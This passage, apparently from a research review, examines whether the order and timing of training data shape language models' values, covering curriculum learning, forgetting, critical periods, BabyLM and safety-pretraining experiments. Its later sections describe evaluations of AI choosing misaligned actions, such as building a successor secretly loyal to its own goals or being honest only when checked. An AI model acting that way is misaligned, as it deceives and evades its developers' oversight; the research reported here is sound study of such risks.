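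Kohlberg scores also measure different things depending on how researchers obtain them. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) had models rank supplied reasons, and a model earned four points each time it ranked a stage five or six reason first. This tests whether a model can recognise a principled reason, while Kasat and colleagues tested whether it could write one. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to place their own reasoning on the scale. It describes this as a test of self-description, since models do not develop through a childhood.

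A model can do well on all three by being fluent in the language of moral principle, which is common in its training text. None of them measures what the model does when following a principle is inconvenient, and Endo's high-scoring Llama model failed in that situation. Kasat and colleagues propose a harder test that uses dilemmas where the most principled-sounding answer leads to the wrong action.

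## How the order of training examples changes a neural network

The models in the checkpoint studies were trained on shuffled text, so the studies can't show whether a different order would have changed the models' values. Researchers have mostly studied training order using images, speech and general text rather than moral lessons, but their results show how order could affect values and how long the effect might last.

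### Swapping two training steps

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong that output is. For any set of examples, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steep the rise is. A basic training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction by subtracting the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, η.

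Suppose a network starts with parameters θ and takes one step on lesson A and one on lesson B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the start. Let H_A and H_B be their curvatures, which determine how much each gradient changes when the parameters move. The effect of swapping the steps then follows from a short calculation:

1. The step on A moves the parameters to θ − ηg_A.
2. B's gradient is different at this new point. For a small step, it is about g_B − ηH_B g_A.
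3. The step on B therefore moves the parameters to about θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.
4. By the same reasoning, B followed by A leads to about θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.
5. Most of the terms cancel, so "A then B" minus "B then A" is about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) names the two parts of the gradient in the second line. The content term, g_B, is the gradient B would have had if A had not come first. The entanglement term, −ηH_B g_A, is the change that A causes in that gradient, and the whole effect of order comes from this term.

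An example with a single parameter makes this concrete. Let lesson A have the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and lesson B the loss ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1. At a starting point of 0, the gradients are −1 for A and 1 for B, and both curvatures are 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two orders give:

| Order | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
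| B then A | 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

In each row, the second step is larger than the first (0.11 instead of 0.1) because the first step moved the parameter further from the second lesson's lowest point. The results differ by −0.02, which matches the formula's value of 0.1² × (−1 − 1).

The formula also works for real networks, at least over a few steps. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested it on small image classifiers and found that the measured gap was 99% to 100% of the predicted one at learning rates up to 0.01. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) used it to predict which of two datasets a language model should train on first to get the lower loss on a third. With one step on each dataset, the predictions were right about 98% of the time for instruction-following data and 99% for preference pairs. With 20 steps on each, they were right 73% and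 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate set of 1,020 trials with Llama models, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50. A developer therefore can't use the formula to predict the effect of months of pretraining.

The derivation also assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient, but most developers use optimisers that keep running averages of past gradients. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out that these averages can add an order effect proportional to η rather than η², which is much larger when η is small.

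### Why the last lesson usually has the most influence

Longer training makes the difference between the two orders far greater. If the one-parameter model trains on A until it stops changing, it reaches 1. If it then trains on B until it stops changing, it reaches −1, and lesson A has no effect on the final value. The opposite order ends at 1.

Early lessons fade in the same way when each one lasts only a single step. At a learning rate of 0.1, every step moves the parameter a tenth of the way towards the current lesson's lowest point and leaves nine tenths of what earlier steps contributed. After 50 steps, the first step has about 0.6% of the last one's influence, because 49 later steps have each shrunk its contribution (0.9^49 ≈ 0.006). Later data therefore matters more unless something counteracts this effect.

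Shuffling counteracts this by preventing a long run of any one lesson at the end of training. If the one-parameter model keeps alternating between A and B, it ends up oscillating between about −0.05 and 0.05, close to an even compromise.

Real networks have many parameters and can often learn a second task without losing the first. Kwapong trained networks to distinguish one pair of handwritten digits and then another pair. When each pair had its own two outputs, accuracy on the first pair fell by 1.3 percentage points on average. When both pairs shared the same two outputs, it fell by 35 points, and in one run it dropped from 99% to about 16%. How much a network forgets therefore depends heavily on whether the tasks compete for the same outputs. By analogy, a model might forget more about kindness if its later lessons on honesty require a different answer to the same question, such as whether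 to praise a bad haircut.

Kwapong also found that the amount a network forgot about a task almost equaled the difference in its performance on that task between the two orders. Kwapong acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition, because a network usually performs close to its best on whatever it learned last. If a developer taught one model about harm and then honesty, and taught another in the opposite order, forgetting alone might explain a difference in their behavior. The difference therefore wouldn't show that learning either norm had helped a model learn the other.

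Developers can reduce forgetting by replaying earlier material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting when models trained on something new. When the original data was unavailable, text the model generated itself worked equally well.

### How a falling learning rate weakens late data

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which reduces the advantage of the most recent examples. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and takes 25 steps on lesson A and then 25 on lesson B. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, the model ends at −0.86, close to B's lowest point. If the rate falls to 0.001 for the steps on B, the model ends at 0.88, close to A's.

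*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that something similar happens in language models. Most developers train these models with AdamW, an optimiser that slightly shrinks the parameters at every step, so the finished parameters are a weighted average of all the updates. An update has more weight if the learning rate was high when it was made, and it loses weight with every later step.

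Bergsma and colleagues tested which data a model had retained by running the finished model on its own training batches. They plotted the loss on each batch against the point in training when the model was first trained on it, and they call the result a training re-evaluation curve. Low points mark data that the model still predicts especially well.

They then tested whether valuable data was best placed at the low point. They trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each copy's training. In one version of the experiment, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The models predicted new code-rich text best when they had trained on the code-rich data shortly before that drop, where the curve was lowest. Later training had overwritten much of the effect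 of earlier data, and data after the drop came too late to change the model much.

Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain why ending training with practice math problems helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. In the larger model, this final phase lasted only about three steps, during which an already tiny learning rate fell to zero. The explanation fits the published details, but nobody has retrained the model to check it.

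If a developer taught a model norms about harm, then fairness, then honesty during pretraining, and the model turned out less honest than expected, the cause could be the low learning rate during the honesty lessons rather than the order of the norms.

### What a lasting effect of early data requires

Lesson B in the example has only one lowest point, so enough training on B leads there from any starting position. The effect of early data can survive long training on later data only if that later training can end at more than one point.

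Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which height represents error and training moves downhill. A basin is a low region that training tends not to leave. Suppose the two models from the table, at −0.01 and 0.01, both train on a third lesson with the loss (θ² − 1)². This landscape has two basins, with lowest points at −1 and 1. The first model ends at −1 and the second at 1. Swapping two early steps made a difference of only 0.02, but the third lesson increases it to 2, and more training on that lesson won't undo it. A single basin with a flat floor can also preserve early differences, because training stops wherever it first reaches the floor.

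In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how easily real networks end up in different basins. They copied a partly trained network, made a tiny change to one copy, and trained both on identical data in an identical order. They then blended the parameters of the two finished networks in various proportions. If the blends had a higher loss than the originals, there was a ridge between the two networks, so they were in different basins. Changing a single parameter near the start of training was enough to put the copies in different basins, but the same change later was not.

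The sensitive phase can be short. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that the random order of examples affected which basin an image classifier reached only during the first 3% of training for a small network and the first 20% for a larger one. The phase may have a different length in language models. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, although further pretraining made some language models less stable.

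If these results carry over, the order of lessons is most likely to steer a model towards one basin at the very beginning of training, and much less likely to do so during post-training. But two networks in different basins don't necessarily behave differently. For example, they may perform the same computation with their neurons arranged in a different order. Kwok and colleagues deliberately trained their networks until they performed about equally well.

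### Critical periods in networks

A critical period is a time early in development when a temporary problem does permanent damage. Kittens that spend this period with one eye covered never see properly with that eye, even after the cover comes off. Biologists usually attribute this to the brain becoming less able to change with age.

Networks can show the same pattern without ageing. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, first trained an image classifier on blurred pictures. Every network then trained on sharp pictures for 160 passes through the data. Those that had started with more than about 40 to 60 passes on blurred pictures did much worse, making up to three times as many errors as a network that had never seen blur. Blur late in training did little harm. The pattern persisted with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate was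 not the cause.

Other early problems did much less damage. Networks that started with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered almost completely. Even starting with random noise was less harmful than starting with blur, apparently because the network learned to ignore fine detail from blur but learned nothing from noise. The lasting harm came from early data that shaped the basic features on which later learning relied. A late introduction to fairness might be more like scrambled labels, from which a network can recover, than like blur, but experiments with images can't settle that.

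In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in a much simpler system. They built networks with two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added to give the answer. When they blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned everything and the blocked one never caught up. Blocking a pathway late in training made no difference. The data determines only the sum of the two pathways' outputs, so many ways of dividing the work between them are equally good, and early experience determines which one the network adopts. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

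Experiments with speech show that early data can leave traces in a network even when its performance suggests that it has forgotten them. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on speech addressed to children, in a first language and then a second. People usually find a second language harder if they start it later, but the models tended to do better with a later start, and continuing the first language for longer did not stop them from forgetting it. Recency explains both results. However, *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models kept internal traces of a first language after an abrupt and complete switch to another.

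Early data can also hinder later learning, which Harwani and Zheng (2026) call primacy bias in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They trained image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks never fully recovered, but large enough ones did almost as well as networks trained on correct labels from the start. Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models predicted English less well than models trained on English from the start.

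The language-model result is harder to interpret because the models that started with English also read much more English overall. Harwani and Zheng judged that each half was long enough for learning to level off, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. In any case, the developmental proposal depends on early lessons making later ones easier, and in these experiments they made later learning harder.

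### Does the path matter once training is over?

Training is path-dependent if the same data in a different order produces a model that behaves differently. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) survey how a network's past can influence its later training, including through the optimiser's running averages and the order of the data. They conclude that training does depend on this past, but argue that researchers need better measurements of how much this matters. They recommend running training twice with the same random choices and one difference, such as the order of two blocks of data, then comparing how the finished models behave.

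Some evidence suggests that the order of training examples has fairly little effect on large models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia language models trained on shuffled text with models trained on text in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Shuffled training was less stable in the smaller models, but this difference narrowed with model size. Together with Harwani and Zheng's image experiments, this suggests that order matters most when a network has little spare capacity.

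*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal et al., 2026) provides better evidence that timing can have a lasting effect on language models. In its experiments, small models trained exactly once on a fixed amount of text about music. Some trained on all of it in a separate stage after pretraining, while others had part or all of it mixed into pretraining. Every model then trained on chemistry, which made it forget some of what it had learned about music.

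Models that had read all the music text late were the best at predicting such text before the chemistry stage, but models that had read some of it early were better afterwards. A test straight after the music stage would therefore have favoured the less durable method. Some of the durability may have come from mixing rather than timing, because the early music text was mixed with other material and the late text was not.

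### Ordering data by difficulty or quality

The best-known reason for ordering training data is that learners might do better if they start with easy examples. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the term "curriculum learning" for this in 2009. In one of their experiments, they first trained a language model on text made up of common words, then gradually expanded the vocabulary. It ended up more accurate than a model trained on the full vocabulary throughout.

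In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders on standard image datasets. Easy-first training gave little or no advantage under normal conditions, but it helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

Curricula can speed up the training of language models. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models using six measures of difficulty, such as text length and variety of vocabulary. In the best cases, models trained with a curriculum matched the accuracy of models trained on shuffled text in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The advantage often shrank by the end of training, but models that began with a curriculum and then switched to shuffled text stayed up to 3.5% ahead.

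An easy-first curriculum might help simply because the better text comes first and the noisy text last. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the text a model had been trained on up to its best checkpoint, then training a new model on it. The new model beat one trained on a random sample of all the text, so selection explained part of the benefit. But it did worse than the model trained on the same text in order. The comparison somewhat favours the ordered model, because the researchers chose the stopping point at which that model had done best. They also used a fixed learning rate, which is unusual in practice.

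The effect of ordering can depend considerably on how the learning rate changes during training. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. Sorting clearly improved predictions of new high-quality text when the learning rate stayed constant. Most of that advantage disappeared when the learning rate fell during training, as it usually does, because the best text came when the model could learn least from it. Luo and colleagues then kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which steadies the final model much as a falling learning rate does. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

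| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Text sorted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Stays level, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Stays level, with checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The differences are small, but the same order can help or hurt depending on the learning-rate schedule. The best results came from averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate only moderately, which put sorted text 1.64% ahead of shuffled text trained on a standard schedule.

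Recency may explain much of this benefit. Luo and colleagues tested predictions on high-quality text, which is also what the sorted models had read last. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, that ending pretraining with high-scoring text improved the model, while putting such text only at the start made almost no difference. They also warn that strict sorting can make a model forget what it learned from earlier text, and recommend returning regularly to text from the whole range of scores. If recency is the cause, the model need not have built on earlier text to benefit from the high-quality text at the end.

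Training on easy examples first is also not always better. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) post-trained three language models on mathematics problems. Whether easy-first or hard-first order worked better depended on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the task.

A curriculum can succeed without resembling a child's education. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered text by how much each example was estimated to affect the model's learning. In pretraining on small datasets, this beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another. The most influential examples tended to be easier, but the study suggests the gains may come from the mechanics of training rather than from any similarity to human development.

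## Teaching language models in the order children learn language

Researchers have tried teaching models in the order children learn far more often for language than for anything resembling values. Language is also a favourable case for the idea, because some later sentence structures contain earlier ones. Children produce sentences like "The boy sang" at about 12 months and "The boy that I saw sang" at about 42 months, according to Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*. If following a child's order does little to help a model learn grammar, a developer has less reason to expect it to help a model learn honesty.

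In *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up*, Shah argues that safety problems often come from gaps between how models generalise and how people learn concepts over time. Shah also argues that developers could design curricula to steer models earlier when the models develop as people do. Shah presents this as a research programme and reports no test of a curriculum's effect on safety.

### The BabyLM challenge

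People need at most about 100 million words to reach a native level in a language, while the Olmo 3 models read trillions of tokens. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) calls this difference the data-efficiency gap. Since 2023, teams in the BabyLM challenge have tried to narrow it by training language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The fourth challenge adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

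Teams may use text the organisers supply. In the 2025 version, 29 million of the 100 million words came from transcripts of speech to children, and the rest from children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one respect, such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence in a pair the higher probability.

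Curricula were the most popular approach in the first BabyLM Challenge. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 of the 31 teams tried one. They ordered sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for a model to predict, or ordered whole collections of text by difficulty. Most of these curricula brought no consistent improvement. The organisers gave an award for a negative result to Martinez and colleagues, who compared several types of curriculum with careful controls and found that none helped consistently. The teams with the highest scores had changed the design of the network.

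The pattern was the same two years later. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that curricula were again the most common approach, but that the best entries had changed the network or its training objective instead.

A competition is an imprecise test of order because the entries differ in many ways at once. The training was also not very childlike. The winner of the first challenge went through its 100 million words of training text more than 450 times, and the organisers later set a limit of ten passes. One winner in 2025 used no speech to children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that researchers don't agree on what mix of text is realistic for a child. It also found that more realistic text had limited and mixed effects on grammar scores,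 and takes this as a sign that models and infants learn syntax differently.

### Ordering text by the age at which people learn its words

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained language models on the same text, changing only its order. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each made one pass through 300 billion tokens. Elgaar and Amiri cut the text into passages of 2,048 tokens and gave each passage three scores: the typical age at which people learn its words, how common the words are, and how varied its verbs are. They trained separate models on the passages sorted by each score, from low to high, and compared them with models trained on shuffled passages.

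Sorting by age of acquisition did not consistently raise or lower accuracy on BLiMP. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average on questions in which a word like "what" stands for the object of the verb. The gain was largest in models of up to 70 million parameters and had disappeared at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on sentences with phrases such as "at most".

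When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order for a small model, the model lost much of the advantage. But sorting by verb variety also changed when the model read each source, so they could not tell whether the verbs or the sources caused the difference.

The same problem weakens the result for age of acquisition. The text came from the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, medical abstracts and web pages. Passages with low scores tended to be code, structured data and specialised text, so a model that began with them did not begin with the kind of language young children hear. The experiment is good evidence that sorting a general corpus by this score doesn't help, but much weaker evidence about a curriculum that starts with the things people say to toddlers.

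### A childlike order against a model-driven one

*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* includes a curriculum that imitates childhood more closely. The model trains first on speech to children, then on unscripted conversation, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and finally books. The researchers compared this with curricula based on a model's own training. They trained a first model on shuffled text and scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient, so typical documents scored high and unusual ones low. They then trained new models on the documents arranged by that score.

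The best model-driven scheme, which produced the 12.4-point gain over random order for a type of model called RoBERTa, involved hardly any ordering. In each pass, the researchers dropped the less influential half of the documents and shuffled the rest. In the schemes that sorted by influence, neither direction reliably beat the other. The researchers suggest that sorting may help by putting similar documents in the same training batch, which either direction would do equally well.

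The childlike order raised RoBERTa's score on the same dataset by 11.77 points, almost as much. However, the shuffled RoBERTa model was a weak baseline, with 46.6% accuracy compared with 54.1% for the shuffled Llama model. Across three datasets, 37 of the 39 RoBERTa models trained on a curriculum beat the shuffled one, including those trained on data sorted in opposite directions. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of dataset and curriculum, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance. Without these weaknesses, the RoBERTa gain would be the best evidence in this literature for copying children.

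Across all the datasets and both types of model, curricula that moved through the text in stages did worse than those that covered the whole dataset in every pass. That counts against teaching models language in the order children learn it, and against finishing moral lessons about harm before starting on fairness.

### Music, then poetry, then prose

*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026) makes a bolder claim for a developmental order. Nomura trained tiny models on piano performances, then English poetry, then Wikipedia prose, and argued that this order is best and mirrors infancy, when babies respond to rhythm and melody before they know any words. After the music phase, Nomura kept the network's internal layers but replaced the parts tied to its vocabulary, since the vocabularies for music and text don't overlap.

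The table shows each model's perplexity on prose, averaged over five runs. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 3 passes through the prose | 423.0 |
| Piano music, then 3 passes through the prose | 373.2 |
| Computer-generated music, then 3 passes through the prose | 371.5 |
| 5 passes through the prose | 367.3 |
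| Piano music, 3 passes through poetry, then 3 passes through the prose | 349.0 |

The headline improvement of 17.5% compares the last row with the first. The full sequence involved much more training, so Nomura added the model with five passes as a control, and the advantage fell to 5.0%. Even this control doesn't match the full amount of training, because it is only as long as the poetry and prose phases together and leaves out the music phase, which could run to 200 passes. Two more passes through the prose helped slightly more than all the music did.

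The remaining 5% may have little to do with development. The full sequence included millions of tokens of English poetry, while the control was trained repeatedly on the same prose. Nomura doesn't report results for models trained on poetry and prose without music, on all three in another order, or on a mixture. Without those comparisons, the experiment can't show that this order is best, or that order matters at all. Computer-generated music worked as well as real performances, although it took three times as much, so the models' gains from music did not require music that a baby would enjoy.

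Nomura tested whether the advantage was just a head start by training models with about 400,000 parameters, roughly twelve times as many as in the main experiment, until each further pass improved perplexity by less than 2.5%. The full sequence still gave better results in all five runs, by 5.5% on average. But a model that is still improving by 2% a pass has not finished learning, and a few passes at that rate would add up to about 5.5%. All five runs also started from the same trained music model.

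An earlier experiment with a much larger model found a weaker effect. In *Lil-Bevo*, Govindarajan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of piano performances for the first BabyLM challenge, mixing the music with text for the first five training passes. In one comparison, the model that had started with music scored slightly higher on 8 of 12 areas of grammar, but 9.1 points lower on a test of tricky questions. They called the effect small and inconsistent.

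The analogy with infancy is also doubtful. Babies respond to rhythm before words, but they hear both from birth. Nomura used the order in which abilities emerge as the order in which to present material. Supporters of a harm-first curriculum do the same.

### The order models follow on their own

Evanson and colleagues tested whether models trained on shuffled text, with no curriculum, learn grammar in the same order as children. They trained 48 small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, each from a different random start, and tested them every 100 steps on 96 grammatical and semantic distinctions. The models tended to learn these distinctions in a similar order to one another, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs.

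They then compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to six years, whose speech other researchers had recorded at home. They could compare only three skills: simple sentences, questions, and relative clauses such as "that I saw". Of the 48 models, 46 learned these skills in the same order as the children, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Because the models all had the same design and were trained on the same text, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 46 independent results would be.

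The order in which the models learned the skills also depended on how learning was measured. In the comparison with children, a skill counted as learned once accuracy passed 55%, and simple sentences came first. When Evanson and colleagues instead measured the time taken to reach 90% of final accuracy, a test of simple sentences was among the last. On relative clauses, the third skill, the models seemed to match the verb to the nearest noun. They did no better than chance when that shortcut gave the wrong answer, so they had not really learned the skill.

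The finding most relevant to dependence is that the models began learning new skills before mastering earlier ones. Scores on about 95% of the tests, easy and hard alike, began to improve within the first 300 steps. The skills developed in parallel but at different speeds, which could be because simple sentences are more common, less complex, or both. Evanson and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

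Later BabyLM challenges have made such comparisons routine. Teams in 2025 had to submit checkpoints, and the organisers compared the order in which models learned words with the ages at which children learn them. Charpentier and colleagues found that grammar scores rose steadily, while the ability to put invented verbs into the past tense did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, but not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people.

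### From grammar to values

A relative clause contains a simpler clause, and this dependence should affect any learner, human or not. Yet models learn grammar from shuffled text, probably because simple sentences appear throughout it and a model can learn from them at any point in training. Pretraining text also contains many simple cases of hurting, sharing and lying. If understanding fairness does depend on understanding harm, a model may be able to learn about harm first and fairness second without anyone ordering the training data.

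This argument is weaker where order might change what a model learns rather than how fast. Most grammar tests have one correct answer, which every curriculum is meant to teach, but a developer teaching honesty worries that the model will learn the wrong rule, such as "be honest when someone is checking". There is some evidence that order can influence which rule a model learns in language. Govindarajan and colleagues cite work by Mueller and Linzen, who found that training on simpler text first could make a model more likely to use the hierarchical structure of sentences.

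One test in the first BabyLM challenge trains a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial pattern, then checks which one the model applies to new cases. The highest score among the leading entries, 0.58, went to a team that had sorted its text collections by difficulty. But that team had also created many extra training samples by recombining pieces of text, and the organisers credited its success to those samples.

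The other big difference is that conduct is much harder to score than grammar. BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each grammatical point, and adults choose the expected sentence 96.4% of the time. Critics cited by Bazin and colleagues object that a model's preference between two sentences depends mainly on their meaning, and that people can judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative. In conduct, the right thing to say about a friend's haircut depends on the friend, and a model that prefers the sentence "She told the truth" may still lie to a user.

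The BabyLM work closest to norms concerns the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. Askari and colleagues tested whether small models were sensitive to violations of these maxims. According to Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children, although the best models trained on that much text come within a few points of adults on grammar.

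## Introducing value data early or late in pretraining

In 2026, three teams also published experiments that introduced text meant to shape a model's values at different points in pretraining. Each team used one kind of material, such as explanations of why a request is dangerous, and none taught one norm before another. The results are therefore relevant to the third premise, that the order of training data changes the values a model generalises, but they can't show whether a model should be taught about harm before honesty.

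### Building safety into pretraining

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in post-training, after it has read a lot of harmful text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, moved this teaching into pretraining. They used a classifier to separate safe web pages from unsafe ones. They rewrote some of the unsafe text to put the dangers in context, and adapted some into examples of a model refusing harmful requests and explaining the moral reasons. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag, which a developer can later use to steer the model away from similar text.

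When Maini and colleagues included safety material from the start of pretraining, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks. Pretraining data can therefore have a large effect on how a model responds to such requests. But their result doesn't show whether the material would have worked as well if they had introduced it later.

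### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing using the same materials. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. They introduced the safety material at the beginning of training for one model, at the 20% point for a second and at the 60% point for a third. The second and third models trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. They also ran a version of the experiment without the harm tags.

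The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after standard post-training, and after a little extra training (fine-tuning) on school mathematics problems. The problems were harmless, but even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's safeguards. In a separate test, an algorithm searched for text that would make each model comply with a harmful request.

The models generated answers in two ways. In ordinary sampling, a model draws each token from the ten most likely. In SafeBeam, it develops ten possible answers at once, estimates how likely each is to be followed by the harm tag, drops the half with the highest estimates and continues with the rest. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

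| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Against the attack algorithm | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

According to the first version of the paper, from January 2026, starting earlier generally makes models more robust. The results better fit the conclusion in a later version, that the best time to start depends on how the model generates its answers.

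The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. It may have learned too little about harm to recognise a harmful request. Another possibility, suggested by Li, Tang and colleagues in *Beyond Safe Data*, is that models can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behaviour. They built an artificial setting in which models easily did this, and found that inserting regular comments about safety into the training text prevented it better than filtering or rewriting the text.

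Starting early did little to reduce helpfulness. Under ordinary sampling, models that started early refused slightly fewer harmless questions. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more, but gave more helpful answers to the rest.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful text from safe text. The probes did best on models that were given value data early, especially those trained with harm tags. But the model given this data from the start of pretraining was not the safest after pretraining under ordinary sampling. As in the checkpoint studies, a model can encode a distinction clearly without acting on it more reliably.

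Sam and colleagues compare a delayed start to the way people usually learn language and arithmetic before learning about wars and tragedies. If the comparison holds, it counts against teaching about harm first, since the models often did better when they trained on ordinary safe text beforehand. However, the 20% point came after 120 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much language as a person needs to become a native speaker, so it is hard to match to a human age.

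### An earlier start also means more data

The main weakness of this experiment is that the models that started on safety material earlier also trained on more of it. If the mixture stayed constant once it began, the model that started at 20% trained on 80% as much safety material as the one that started at 0%, and the model that started at 60% trained on 40% as much. A difference between the models could therefore come from the amount of safety material rather than the timing. Sam and colleagues acknowledged this in the first version of the paper.

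The amount of safety data can't explain all the results. If more were always better, the model that started at 0% would have won every comparison, but it often lost under ordinary sampling. According to the later version, safety also did not rise steadily with the amount of data. But the amount could well explain the results with SafeBeam, which relies on the model having learned what the harm tag means, because the model that started at 0% had seen the most tags.

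Once a model in this experiment started training on safety material, it continued to do so until the end of pretraining, so models that started early were trained on it both early and late. Neither this experiment nor the two described next tested whether what a model learned early about harm would last through a long period of training on other norms.

The error bars for ordinary sampling also come from generating several sets of answers with the same models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if Sam and colleagues repeated the pretraining.

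### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied training text about AI. They suspected that models learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, so a model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines may be more likely to act treacherously.

To test this, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions that each ask an AI to choose between two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, they used language models to generate thousands of news reports, research papers, textbook chapters, film summaries and other documents about AI systems in similar situations. In one set of documents the AI behaves well, and in another it behaves badly. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, to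 test whether any effect generalised.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Some were trained on the documents throughout both phases, where they made up about 1% of the text, and others only in midtraining. A third group was trained on them in an extra phase of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, mixed half and half with text repeated from midtraining. All the models then went through the same post-training.

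The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions, depending on when they read about well-behaved AI.

| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Final phase only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

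Before post-training, the models that read the documents last improved most, as one would expect if recent data has the most influence. Post-training then undid part of the improvement. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about people misusing AI, while the documents were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power.

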